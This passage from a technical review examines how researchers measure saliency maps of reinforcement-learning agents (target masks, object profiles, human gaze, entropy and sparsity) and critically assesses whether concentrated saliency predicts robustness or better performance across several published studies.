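*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures, along with saliency entropy, for four agents of the Dreamer family. These agents learn an internal model of their environment and train their policy on imagined sequences. The study is mainly about robustness to disturbance. On 20 simulated control tasks, an attacker with full access to the network changes each pixel by at most a small amount $\epsilon$, choosing the changes that do the most damage. Five versions of the attack target different parts of the agent, such as its policy, its value estimate or its internal state.

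The robustness score is the area under the curve of performance against $\epsilon$, scaled so that 1 means full performance at every $\epsilon$. R2-Dreamer had the best average score across random noise and the five attacks, with 0.612 on ten robot-arm tasks and 0.452 on ten other control tasks. Dreamer-InfoNCE scored 0.590 and 0.406, and Dreamer-Pro came last on both sets. Zhang and colleagues combined these results with tests of recovery, occasional attacks and defences to produce the ranking in the table below.

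The saliency maps come from a task in which a jointed arm has to reach a target. They show how much the policy's average action changed as each patch of the image was covered in turn. All the values come from the 20th frame of a single run, and the values under attack are averages over the five attacks.

| Agent | Robustness rank | Target share, undisturbed → attacked | Centre distance in pixels, undisturbed → attacked | Entropy, undisturbed → attacked |
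|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer | 1 | 0.0301 → 0.0181 | 12.2 → 14.1 | 0.9799 → 0.9813 |
| Dreamer | 2 | 0.0342 → 0.0209 | 15.3 → 14.3 | 0.9794 → 0.9780 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 3 | 0.0347 → 0.0246 | 14.6 → 13.4 | 0.9818 → 0.9867 |
| Dreamer-Pro | 4 | 0.0370 → 0.0283 | 10.9 → 13.7 | 0.9859 → 0.9886 |

In the undisturbed maps, the more robust the agent, the smaller the share of its saliency that fell on the target. Zhang and colleagues note that R2-Dreamer's undisturbed map is not perfectly concentrated on the target, which understates the spread, since 97% of the saliency lies elsewhere. Under attack, the target share fell for all four agents, but R2-Dreamer lost 40% of its share and Dreamer-Pro only 24%.

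This is not evidence that relying on the target makes an agent fragile. Four agents would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, and another frame could easily change the order. The other two measures also rank the agents differently from the target share. By entropy, the two most robust agents have the most concentrated maps. By centre distance, Dreamer-Pro does best, R2-Dreamer second and Dreamer last.

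The entropies also cast doubt on the centre distances. Values this close to 1 make sense only as fractions of the maximum, and on that scale 0.98 means that the map is nearly even, equivalent to about 3,500 equally bright pixels out of 4,096 on a 64 by 64 frame. The centre of mass of such a map must be near the middle of the frame, so the centre distances probably depend more on where the target is than on what the agents learned. Zhang and colleagues treat the saliency results as complementary evidence, and warn that a shorter centre distance under attack does not mean that an agent is more robust.

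### Scoring a map against a mask

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, scored maps on five tasks. They trained agents to control simulated bodies against a plain background, then tested them with videos behind the bodies. They turned each gradient map into a mask by keeping the brightest 5% of pixels, or 10% for the two tasks with a walking figure. They then compared how well the agents picked out the task-relevant region.

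Two of their scores are standard for classifiers. The F1 score combines precision (the fraction of marked pixels that are relevant) with recall (the fraction of relevant pixels that are marked). AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so random scoring would give 0.5. The last column gives the average return on the same five tasks, out of a maximum of roughly 1,000.

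| Training method | AUC | F1 | Average return with video backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 0.833 | 0.462 | 467 |
| SGQN | 0.862 | 0.463 | 747 |
| SCPL (their own) | 0.908 | 0.566 | 853 |

AUC rises with the return, which fits the idea that agents do better on unseen scenes if they rely on the right pixels. The F1 scores fit it less well, because SVEA and SGQN score almost the same although SGQN's return is 60% higher. Part of the reason may be the fixed cutoff. If the relevant region covers 2% of the frame and the mask always marks 5%, F1 cannot exceed 0.57 even if every relevant pixel is marked.

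The comparison also favours two of the three methods. SGQN, from *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trains the value function to produce the same output when given only its own most salient pixels, and SCPL includes a similar term. Both therefore optimise something close to what the scores measure, unlike SVEA. Sun and colleagues do not explain how they decided which pixels were relevant, and they chose the cutoff by looking at maps made with different values. Three methods are also too few to show that better-placed saliency causes better returns.

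### A profile of labelled objects

A mask reduces everything to relevant or irrelevant. Beylier and colleagues keep the objects separate in what they call a hierarchical attention profile. They start from layer-wise relevance propagation and proceed in two stages. The first hands the output's relevance back to the network's last hidden layer and keeps the smallest set $S$ of units that together hold at least 90% of it. The second starts from each of these units in turn and hands its relevance back to the pixels. The score of object $o_j$ is

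$$h(o_j) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\,\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in P_j} R^{(k)}_p(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of stored inputs, $R_k(x)$ the relevance of unit $k$ to the output, $R^{(k)}_p(x)$ the relevance of pixel $p$ to unit $k$, and $P_j$ the pixels of the object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two units hold 0.6 and 0.3 of the relevance, and that the ball's pixels receive half of the first unit's relevance and a tenth of the second's. The ball then scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.33 on that input.

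Every stored input must show all the objects, with no overlaps. For the Atari games, the positions of moving objects come from the console's memory. The profile normally leaves out the background and gives each object's importance relative to the others. Two agents can therefore have the same profile even if one has far more saliency on empty space.

The profile is one part of a five-part method, which Beylier and colleagues designed to answer common criticisms of saliency maps:

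- Quantify the maps with the profile, so that nobody has to interpret pictures by eye.
- Compare agents under controlled conditions, because large or high-contrast objects can attract saliency whatever the agent has learned.
- Test behaviour, because a profile alone cannot establish that the policy uses an object.
- Track the profile during training on the same inputs, so that any change must come from the network's weights.
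- Repeat the analysis with other saliency methods.

**Four algorithms on Atari.** The first case study trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. Two of the algorithms, A2C and PPO, learn a policy from recent play. The other two, DQN and QR-DQN, learn the values of actions and reuse old experience stored in a replay buffer. In Breakout, every agent's saliency first shifted from the bricks and the on-screen score towards the ball and the paddle, before the agent's results had noticeably improved. For DQN and QR-DQN, saliency later shifted back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of it, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. Final game scores did not follow the same split, since QR-DQN finished at around 400 points, like A2C and PPO, while DQN reached about 200.

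DQN and QR-DQN were the two algorithms that failed the earlier test, in which the bricks changed colour. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any of the four algorithms. Beylier and colleagues then looked for a cause by varying the size of the replay buffer from 100 to a million stored steps. Larger buffers raised the share of saliency on the bricks from about 25% to about 60%, but DQN agents with small buffers coped better with the new colours. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

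The bricks are part of the task in Breakout, so any sensible task mask would include them along with the ball and the paddle. The recolouring and the comparison between algorithms revealed the fragile agents, which a high target share on that mask would not have done.

The profiles differed by algorithm in all four games. The separation ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man, on a scale where 0 means that agents trained with different algorithms are as alike as agents trained with the same one, and 1 means complete separation.

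**Pong with different rewards.** The second study used three versions of a custom Pong game. The first had one ball and the usual rewards, and the second added another ball that had no effect on reward. In the third, the agent also gained a point for hitting the second ball and lost one for missing it. Across 50 agents per version, saliency was highest on the first ball when the second ball didn't affect reward, and on the second ball when it did. The separation between the two-ball versions was 0.97.

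For the behavioural test, 20 agents from each version played 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. They mostly went for the ball with more saliency, and swapping the colours made no difference. Agents that earned no reward for the second ball still had some saliency on it and sometimes chased it, which their scores would not have shown. The second ball's movement also differed between the versions. It passed straight through the opponent's paddle when it earned a reward and bounced off when it did not, which may explain some of the difference in the profiles.

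**A muscle-driven arm.** In the last study, PPO agents controlled a simulated arm with 26 muscles and 5 joints, using camera images and proprioception, the body's sense of its own position and movement. In one task, the agent had to use a joystick to drive a remote-controlled car into a parking space. Proprioception gained relevance while the reward depended on reaching the joystick, and vision became the more relevant input once the reward depended on parking. In the other task, the agent had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour shown on a screen. Proprioception had the larger share of relevance throughout this task.

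Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were. They trained ten more agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm, and these agents had significantly more saliency on the buttons (p = 0.009). They scored far lower because their task was harder, averaging −4.5 against 76.4 for the original agents, so more saliency on the "right" object did not mean better performance. Relying on proprioception is also sensible if the buttons never move. Moving the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones would test memorisation more directly.

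The main results for Breakout and the custom Pong also appeared with gradients, SmoothGrad and a blur method, although the size of the shares varied. SmoothGrad exaggerated the saliency of the bricks for PPO and A2C, possibly because saliency from the ball and the score display spilled over into them. The button result went in the same direction with gradients, but the statistical test was inconclusive. In the custom Pong, all three methods put more than 60% of the saliency on the background, so a profile based on them describes less than half of the map.

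### Human gaze as the reference

*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2021) compared PPO agents with expert human players on six Atari games. Players' eye movements at normal speed are too rushed to serve as a reference, so the study used gaze recorded in a version of the games that let people take their time over each frame. Because agents also get into situations that experts avoid, Guo and colleagues trained a network on the recordings to predict where a person would look in any frame. The reference is therefore an estimate, and its correlation with real gaze on held-out recordings was 0.562.

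They made the agents' maps with the blur method and averaged them over five training runs, whose maps were almost the same (correlation 0.924). They then compared them with the predicted gaze on 100 frames per game in two ways. The first is the ordinary correlation between the two maps, pixel by pixel. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$KL(P, Q) = \sum_i Q_i \log \frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

where $P$ is the agent's map and $Q$ the human one (the actual formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). A pixel that people look at and the agent ignores has a high $Q_i$ and a low $P_i$, so it adds a lot to the sum. A pixel that only the agent relies on adds almost nothing. This asymmetry is deliberate. People can keep track of an object without looking at it, so a lack of gaze does not prove that the object is unimportant.

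Before training, the correlation between the saliency maps and human gaze was already 0.170, since even a random network responds to bright shapes and edges. By the end of training, it had risen to 0.320. The increase is clear, but the resemblance is still weak, as a correlation of 0.32 means the two maps share only about 10% of their variance.

Similarity also followed the game score, with an average correlation of 0.813 over the course of training. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate whether or not one depends on the other, so this figure is weaker evidence of a link than it appears. The evidence is somewhat stronger because similarity to other references correlated less with the score, at 0.404 for a map of moving things and −0.258 for a map of eye-catching colours and edges. But in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of exploration with rare rewards, the maps became more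 human-like even though the agents never scored a point.

Comparing agents across algorithms avoids the problem of shared trends. Guo and colleagues took ready-made agents from six other algorithms and correlated the agents' similarity to human gaze with their scores. The correlation averaged 0.631 over five games, but ranged from 0.927 in Ms. Pac-Man to 0.298 in Frostbite, where it was not statistically significant.

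They also examined frames just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less human-like than usual, and the agent often missed the enemy that a person would watch. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, a submarine game, the maps were more human-like than usual. The Ms. Pac-Man agent's map was bright on the ghost, but the agent ran into it. Highlights in the right place are evidence that the agent has picked up the relevant information, but it can still act badly on that information.

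Results were similarly mixed on late-game frames that the agents had never reached. Similarity dropped in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, where new kinds of objects appear, but not in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, where the familiar objects only become faster and more numerous.

### Who decides what matters

A weakness of these measures is that someone has to decide in advance what a good agent should rely on. In the reaching task of Zhang and colleagues, the target region leaves out the arm, although an agent can't steer the arm without knowing where it is. An agent with all its saliency on the arm would have a target share of zero. *STAR* (2026) has the same problem. It uses the target share to evaluate robots that follow written instructions, and its target region covers only the object the robot has to handle. Saliency on the robot itself therefore counts as a miss, just like saliency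 on the background.

*Segment to Focus* (2026) shows what a hand-drawn mask can leave out. It describes a network that infers from video which action took place between one frame and the next. The mask used in training marked only a running cheetah as relevant, but the saliency maps also highlighted the ground under the cheetah's feet. This makes sense because a runner moves by pushing against the ground.

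It is less clear whether the ground should count as relevant. The benchmark that Sun and colleagues used has an easier version, in which a video replaces only the background, and a harder one, in which it also replaces the ground and shadows. *Look where you look!* reports that SVEA's average return fell from 836 in the easier version to 468 in the harder one. Relying on the ground may allow high reward in training but hurt performance on unseen scenes, so a mask has to reflect what the researcher means by good behaviour.

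Using human gaze as the reference only partly removes the researcher's judgment about what matters. People rarely look at the number of lives left or the oxygen gauge, because they can check these now and then and remember them. Guo and colleagues found that agents trained to give more weight to distant rewards (a discount factor of 0.9999) relied heavily on such displays, so their attention matched human gaze less closely. These agents did play worse, but the oxygen gauge still matters in a game where the submarine can run out of air. When comparing algorithms, Guo and colleagues also cropped the score display out of the images because agents that estimate values tend to rely on it, a reasonable choice that still involved judging what should matter.

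A better reply is to build the task so that its designers know what matters. In the custom Pong, they knew which ball earned reward because they had written the rewards. Another reply is to avoid naming a target. An object profile can show that two groups of agents rely on different things without claiming that either is right, and a test such as recolouring the bricks can then show whether the difference matters. *STAR* also pairs its target share with a test that hides the object and measures the effect inside the network.

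Neither reply removes the need for labels, and the labels affect the result. Beylier and colleagues relabelled the parking task at four levels of detail, from whole objects down to individual shapes, and added deliberate mistakes. Dropping an object changed the profile most when the labels were coarse, while swapping labels changed it most when they were very fine. Object size also affects the result. When they doubled the ball's size in Pong, its share rose even in an untrained network. Measuring the untrained network as a baseline would show how much of a share comes from size alone.

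Object-detection software would save labour and make the outlines more consistent, but people would still have to decide which objects matter. The software would also miss anything that is not an object. In Pong, a good move depends largely on the vertical distance between the ball and the paddle, and on how fast the ball is approaching. No set of pixels corresponds to either quantity, so an agent that has learned to compute them could have the same profile as one that only reacts to the two shapes.

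## Whether better agents have more concentrated saliency

Researchers can measure concentration without deciding which parts of the frame matter. If concentrated maps reliably came from good agents, they could therefore learn something about an agent's quality without labelling a single object. People who see a few bright spots on a dark screen and conclude that training went well are relying on an argument of roughly this form:

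1. The saliency map shows which features the agent uses.
2. The task needs only a few features.
3. An agent that uses only a few features uses the ones the task needs.
4. So an agent with a concentrated map is a good agent.

### What the argument assumes

The argument fails if the map is not faithful, or if the agent relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts reward in training but stops doing so when conditions change. Whether it holds also depends on the task. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) tested agents that mask part of their own input, using several sparsity settings with ten training runs each. In Dodgeball, a Procgen game of throwing and avoiding balls, every setting improved success on unseen levels. In Maze, sparsity helped much less. This is plausible because a good reaction to a flying ball depends on a few nearby objects, while the route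 through a maze can depend on walls anywhere in the frame.

The same paper gives a reason to expect too much sparsity to hurt. A mask that removes too much leaves the policy with small, specific details that are unlikely to carry over to new levels. The best agents might then have moderately concentrated maps, and a simple correlation between concentration and quality could be close to zero even though the two are related.

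Even if all three premises hold, an agent can use the right features and still act badly. For example, the Ms. Pac-Man agent of Guo and colleagues ran into a ghost that the saliency map highlighted.

Even a real correlation could be of little use for judging a particular agent. Suppose half of all agents are good, and 80% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones have concentrated maps. Seeing a concentrated map raises the probability that the agent is good from 50% to only 57%. Papers that show the maps of successful agents help to estimate how often good agents have concentrated maps, but the inference depends just as much on how often bad agents have them.

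### Comparisons made by eye

Some evidence for the correlation comes from comparing agents at different stages of training. Greydanus and colleagues saved copies of their Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong agents every ten million frames and made saliency maps for each copy, using frames from games that the finished agents had played. The early Breakout maps were unfocused. Later, the policy map was brightest on the ball and paddle, and the value map on the upper left corner, where the agent tunnels through the bricks. The early Space Invaders maps were also unfocused. Halfway through training, saliency was on the shield in front of the ship and the agents fired upwards without aiming, while the finished agent aimed at individual aliens. The Pong maps changed little, shifting only slightly towards the ball.

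Greydanus and colleagues compared early and later copies of agents in three games, apparently with one agent per game, and judged by eye how focused the saliency maps were. They showed every copy the same frames, which makes the maps comparable but also puts the early copies in situations they rarely reach by themselves, such as a half-finished tunnel in Breakout. The early copies' maps may be scattered partly because the screens are unfamiliar.

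The choice of frame matters even for a fully trained agent. In Breakout, the value map was nearly inactive in one frame, became bright on the far left of the wall 20 frames later, and stayed bright there for the next 70. A comparison based on a few frames could easily sample one agent before such a change and another after it.

Beylier and colleagues tracked how saliency shifted between objects as agents trained on their custom Pong game, with ten agents per version. Saliency was highest first on the score displays, then on the balls, then on the opponent's paddle and finally on the agent's own paddle. The last shift coincided with better play. Their object profiles leave out the background, so the early maps as a whole may still have been diffuse, but among the objects, saliency was already higher on the wrong ones.

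Greydanus and colleagues also interpret focus differently from game to game. They take the unfocused early maps in Breakout as a sign that the agent is still learning what matters, but the very narrow map of their strong Pong agent as evidence of overfitting. Their agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro never reached human scores, and they describe these agents as stuck focusing on distracting objects, such as the distant mountains in Enduro. Each interpretation may be right, but each relies on knowing more about the agent than how focused its map is.

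**Driving in altered scenery.** *Domain Adaptation In Reinforcement Learning Via Latent Unified State Representation* (Xing, Nagata and colleagues, 2021) compared finished agents trained in different ways. Its method, LUSR, first trains an encoder on 500,000 images from five versions of a car-racing game that differ in colour and pattern. The encoder learns to separate what the versions have in common, such as the shape of the road, from what differs between them. The driving agent receives only the common part. It trains on the original version and then drives in six altered ones, two of which were also absent from the encoder's training images.

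Xing and colleagues used the blur method to compare LUSR with four other approaches. Three of these (VAE-Embedding, DARLA and CURL) also compress the image, but they still pass the agent details specific to each version of the game. The fourth, CycleGAN, repaints altered images to look like the original game. The scores below are averages over three agents per approach, with the six altered versions averaged together.

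| Approach | Map, as Xing and colleagues describe it | Score in the original version | Score in the altered versions | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUSR | centralised | 805 | 779 | 97% |
| CycleGAN | diffuse | 709 | 704 | 99% |
| VAE-Embedding | diffuse | 817 | 423 | 52% |
| DARLA (best of three settings) | diffuse | 851 | 376 | 44% |
| CURL | diffuse | 749 | 41 | 5% |

The LUSR agent's saliency was mainly on the middle of the road, while the other agents' saliency was more spread out and closer to the road's edges. Xing and colleagues suggest this may explain why LUSR generalises better, because the contrast at the edges changes with the colour of the grass.

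LUSR has the highest average score in the altered versions, but CycleGAN, whose map is diffuse, kept slightly more of its original score. Relying on the edges probably lowers CycleGAN's score only a little, because the repainting restores their usual colours before the agent acts. Concentrated saliency is not associated with high reward in training either, since two of the approaches with diffuse maps scored higher than LUSR in the original version.

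The location of LUSR's saliency is also hard to interpret. Blurring hardly changes a patch of even colour, so if the saliency map is bright in the middle of a plain grey road, the cause is probably something nearby that the blur also reaches, such as the car or the road's edges. The LUSR agent may therefore depend on the edges too, even though its map is brightest between them.

**Curious agents in CoinRun.** In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) compared five agents on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin. Each agent trained for a million steps on ten levels. One agent, ICM, earned extra reward for reaching situations that its model of the game failed to predict. Pandev made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation and with Grad-CAM, a gradient method that works on a network's convolutional layers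 and gives coarser maps. ICM's maps became increasingly precise, highlighting platform edges and collectable items. DQN earned little reward, and its maps were broad and often misplaced.

Pandev chose these two agents for the visual comparison because they contrasted clearly, but the paper's own measurements contradict that comparison. Grad-CAM coverage, presumably the share of the frame that the map marks, was highest of the five for ICM (37.6%) and lowest for DQN (28.1%). Pandev counts high coverage as a strength, and elsewhere in the paper describes DQN's saliency as narrower. PPO and a transformer-based agent earned the highest and most stable game rewards, and neither was the "focused" example. With only five agents, a correlation between coverage and reward would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

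All three studies rely on people judging by eye which saliency maps are focused. Atrey and colleagues warn that human observers easily see correlations that aren't there. They tested the natural expectation that an enemy's saliency depends on its distance from the player, and found no substantial correlation.

### Image resolution and sparsity in Starpilot

Trumpp and colleagues measured concentration instead of judging it by eye. They built a version of Procgen that draws the same scene at widths from 48 to 112 pixels, so a larger image shows more detail but no more of the level. They trained agents with two networks that have identical convolutional layers but process the final feature map differently. Impala, the standard choice, gives every location in the map its own weights in the following layer. Impoola first averages each channel of the map over all locations.

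In the networks used for the saliency analysis, Impala's layer has about 1.05 million weights at a width of 64 pixels and 3.2 million at 112, while Impoola's has 16,384 at any resolution. On unseen levels, Impoola's average score over the 16 games rose with resolution and reached 0.674 at 112 pixels. Impala's best score was 0.527, at 80 pixels.

To measure concentration, Trumpp and colleagues took the absolute gradient at each pixel, rescaled each frame so that its 99th percentile became 1, and capped higher values at 1. They then calculated the share of pixels below 0.1, which they call mask sparsity, and averaged it over all frames of five episodes. For comparison, a map of Gaussian noise would score about 0.20.

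In Starpilot, a shooting game, Impoola's policy sparsity rose from about 0.72 at 64 pixels to 0.82 at 112. Impala's policy sparsity on unseen levels stayed largely constant, and its policy maps remained diffuse. The sparsity of the broad value maps hardly changed for either network. Trumpp and colleagues reason that small objects blur at low resolution and become distinct again in larger images, but that only some networks can use the extra detail. They suggest that the higher scores come from more localised attention.

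Geometry could account for much of the rise in sparsity. The following check is a separate calculation and does not come from the paper. Suppose the highlights follow the outlines of objects and have a fixed thickness in pixels. If the image is $R$ pixels wide, the number of highlighted pixels grows with $R$, while the total number of pixels grows with $R^2$. The highlighted share therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/R$. Starting from the 28% of pixels that were above the threshold at 64 pixels, this gives

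$$1 - \text{sparsity at 112 pixels} = 0.28 \times \frac{64}{112} = 0.16$$

The predicted sparsity is 0.84, slightly more than the 0.82 that Trumpp and colleagues measured. An agent that used exactly the same outlines at both resolutions would therefore show the whole increase in sparsity. The number of highlighted pixels roughly doubled, from about 1,150 to about 2,260, but their share of the image fell.

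Impala's sparsity stayed flat as image resolution increased, which is evidence against a purely geometric explanation. Both networks received images of the same game at the same resolutions, so if sharper outlines were enough to raise sparsity, Impala's should have risen too. Its highlighted area must have grown about as fast as the image, either because its highlights fill whole regions or because its maps became more diffuse as the outlines became thinner.

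The difference between the two networks may therefore not reflect what they learned. Impoola averages over its final feature map, which passes the same gradient back to every location, so any difference in gradient between a projectile and empty space must come from the convolutional layers. Impala has separate weights for each location, including those that usually show background, and these weights can add scattered gradients. Computing the sparsity of untrained networks at each resolution would show how much of the gap comes from the design alone. Shrinking the 112-pixel maps to 64 pixels before applying the threshold would test the geometric explanation, because a purely geometric rise should then mostly disappear.

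It is also unclear whether the narrower maps are related to the better scores. When Trumpp and colleagues cut the output of Impala's large layer from 256 numbers to 50, its scores fell on the training levels but rose on unseen ones. They think the smaller layer acts as a regulariser, making it harder for the network to memorise its training levels, and that Impoola benefits from the same effect. Less memorisation could separately cause both the higher scores on new levels and the narrower maps. Measuring the sparsity of the cut-down Impala's maps would be a useful test, since it has Impala's design but generalises better.

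Trumpp and colleagues picked Starpilot partly because higher resolution helps agents a lot there, whereas agents in CoinRun and Jumper gained little from it. If Impoola's sparsity rose just as much in those two games, it would be hard to argue that sparsity reflects better play.

### Robot arms and a misleading cube

Dai and colleagues compared saliency maps with measured losses of performance. They trained agents to reach a red ball, seen through a camera, with one of two simulated robot arms, Fetch or Jaco. Some agents trained with the simulator's standard visuals, and others with randomised visuals, in which the colours and textures of everything except the ball kept changing. Half the agents also received proprioception. Each combination of arm, visuals and proprioception had five training runs, which made 40 agents. Success means the share of fixed target positions (80 for Fetch and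 250 for Jaco) that the arm reached within 20 time steps.

Some of the results support the link between focus and robustness. Dai and colleagues conclude from the maps that agents without proprioception use fewer, more reliable visual cues when trained on randomised visuals. Agents trained on randomised visuals, with or without proprioception, were also nearly always more robust. For example, adding a yellow ball to the scene cut the success of the Jaco agents with proprioception from 0.995 to 0.451 after training on standard visuals, but only from 0.991 to 0.987 after training on randomised ones.

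The advantage had limits. The Jaco agents trained on randomised visuals without proprioception reached only 65.0% of the targets under standard visuals, compared with 99.5% for those trained on standard visuals. When the camera moved by 20 cm, the success rate of the Fetch agents trained on randomised visuals with proprioception fell from 99.7% to 15.3%. Using fewer cues was associated with robustness to added objects, but not to every kind of disturbance.

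The comparison between individual maps and losses is even less favourable. Dai and colleagues added a red cube of the same width and colour as the ball and checked whether the agents' maps highlighted it. The table lists the agents for which they describe the result.

| Arm and training visuals | Proprioception | Saliency on the cube | Success without → with the cube | Best run only, cube in nine places |
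|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, standard | no | yes | 1.000 → 0.775 | 0.44 |
| Fetch, standard | yes | yes | 1.000 → 0.243 | 0.35 |
| Fetch, randomised | no | no | 0.983 → 0.913 | 0.50 |
| Fetch, randomised | yes | yes | 0.997 → 0.963 | 0.49 |
| Jaco, standard | no | large | 0.995 → 0.274 | 0.18 |
| Jaco, standard | yes | minimal | 0.995 → 0.258 | 0.20 |

Among the Fetch agents trained on randomised visuals, those without saliency on the cube lost 7 percentage points, and those with it lost about 3. The two groups of Jaco agents had very different amounts of saliency on the cube, but both lost more than 70 points. The Fetch agent trained on standard visuals without proprioception also had saliency on the yellow ball, but its success in that condition only fell from 1.000 to 0.993.

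The saliency maps may not match the success rates in the fourth column because the maps come from the best of the five training runs, while the success rates are averages over all five. The last column avoids this problem by reporting a second test, in which Dai and colleagues used only the best run and moved the cube to nine places. In this test, the two Fetch agents trained on randomised visuals were almost equally successful, as were the two Jaco agents, so the differences in saliency still did not correspond to differences in performance. These Fetch agents also did much worse than in the original test, which suggests that testing with the cube in only one position can make agents seem more robust than they are.

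The mismatch may arise partly because the two measurements cover different timescales. The saliency map shows how much the agent's output changes when one spot in a single frame is covered, whereas success depends on where the arm ends up after as many as 20 steps. A small bias towards the cube in each action could add up over an episode, and the agent could correct a large change in one action with the next.

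Dai and colleagues also give an example of important saliency that is easy to overlook. The Jaco agents trained on randomised visuals without proprioception can only find the arm by looking at it, and making the arm invisible cut their success from 0.650 to 0.007. Yet the saliency around the arm is so faint that it may appear to be absent. A threshold could easily remove it, which would make the map score as more concentrated even though the agent depends on seeing the arm.

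### What a proper test would need

None of these studies directly tests whether an agent's performance correlates with how concentrated its saliency is. Dai and colleagues trained 40 agents but made maps for only the best run in each condition, and they did not measure concentration. Trumpp and colleagues measured concentration, but only in one game, and resolution and network design changed at the same time.

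A proper test would need many agents. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 requires about 30 agents, and the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85. Copies of one agent saved at different points in training do not count as separate agents, since shared trends during training would inflate the correlation.

It is also difficult to find agents that differ in quality for reasons that do not directly change their maps. Changing only the random seed is not enough. Guo and colleagues found that such agents have almost identical maps, and their scores may also be too similar. Varying the network changes how gradients travel through it, as the comparison of Impala and Impoola shows. Varying the number of training levels may be better, because it affects success on unseen levels without changing the network or the game. Researchers should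 calculate the correlation separately for each game and type of network, since pooling the results could produce a correlation that is absent from every group.

A comparison should apply the same saliency method to the same output of every agent, using the same stored frames. The frames should come from games played by agents of all levels, so that weak agents aren't tested only on unfamiliar screens.

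The researchers should choose the measure of concentration and define good behaviour before seeing any results. Five measures, two outputs and two saliency methods give 20 possible correlations. If concentration were unrelated to quality and the 20 results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would be statistically significant at the 5% level. The results would not be fully independent, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

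Two existing studies come close to this design. Guo and colleagues trained 540 agents and used one saliency method throughout, with maps scaled to sum to 1, so calculating their entropy or Gini index would take little extra work. In their experiments with the discount factor, agents with a value of 0.9999 relied on displays such as the number of lives and played poorly. In Breakout, an agent with 0.9 had most of its saliency on the ball, while one with the usual 0.99 had saliency on both the ball and the lives. Agents with 0.9 scored best on average over the six games, so the best and worst agents may both have narrower maps than agents with 0.99.

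The Atari experiments of Beylier and colleagues use 40 agents per game and, for Breakout, measure robustness by recolouring the bricks. A concentration score could also be computed from the same saliency maps. However, there are only ten agents per algorithm, so within a single algorithm the experiments could detect only a strong correlation with concentration.

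## Training agents to concentrate on fewer features

Even a strong correlation between concentration and performance would not show that concentration improves behaviour. Good training might narrow the map as a side effect, or something else, such as less memorisation, might cause both. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing concentration deliberately, and have done so by adding a penalty to the loss (the quantity that training minimises), redesigning the network, and hiding parts of the screen. Most wanted clearer maps or better generalisation and did not measure how concentrated the resulting maps were, so their experiments test the link only indirectly.

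### A penalty on attention entropy

The most direct attempt came from AI Safety Camp, a short research programme, in May 2019. Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues took an Atari agent with attention layers after its convolutional layers and added the entropy of the final attention layer to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda H(A)$$

$H(A)$ is the entropy of the attention map, calculated from the share $A_i$ at each location $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a softmax computes the shares from scores $z_i$, a short calculation gives the effect of one training step on each score:

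$$\Delta z_i \propto \lambda A_i (\ln A_i + H)$$

This is positive when $A_i$ is above $e^{-H}$, so locations with more than that share gain attention and the others lose it. The penalty contains no information about the task and only amplifies the agent's existing preferences, which may be poor early in training. For example, in the custom Pong game of Beylier and colleagues, saliency was at first highest on the score displays.

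Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues trained agents with PPO on six Atari games for 10 million frames each. With $\lambda = 0.0005$, training was no slower than without the penalty. This penalty is weak, because entropy on a grid of 100 locations cannot exceed 4.6, so the penalty would add at most 0.0023 to the loss. In five games, they found a value of $\lambda$ that noticeably lowered the entropy without lowering the average reward. The exception was BeamRider, where no agent played well with or without the penalty, probably because PPO only starts to learn that game after about 10 million frames. They warn that too strong a penalty would keep an agent from relating objects that are far apart.

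Agents with similar scores can therefore have attention maps with clearly different entropies, so entropy is a poor guide to training reward, at least in this range. The project did not test the agents on unseen levels or with disturbances. The penalty applies to the attention layer, not to pixels. Each attention location draws on a large patch of the screen, so a network could satisfy the penalty by using its convolutional layers to carry information from elsewhere to the few locations that keep their weight.

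### Crisp maps and lower scores

*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) builds attention into the network without any penalty. Its attention module multiplies each location in the last convolutional layer by a learned positive weight. The weights need not sum to 1, so the module can weight every location equally and is not forced to concentrate on a few.

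They tried the module on two kinds of convolutional layers. "Sparse" layers are those of the standard Atari network, in which each location covers a large patch of the screen. "Dense" layers have smaller, more closely spaced patches, so they make crisper maps. The Dense version also produces so many locations that the network only fits in memory if it sums over them after the attention step (sum-pooling). The scores below are averages over five training runs.

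| Game | Standard network | Sparse | Sparse with sum-pooling | Dense with sum-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 3,356 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 520 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 1,917 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,317 | 4,977 |
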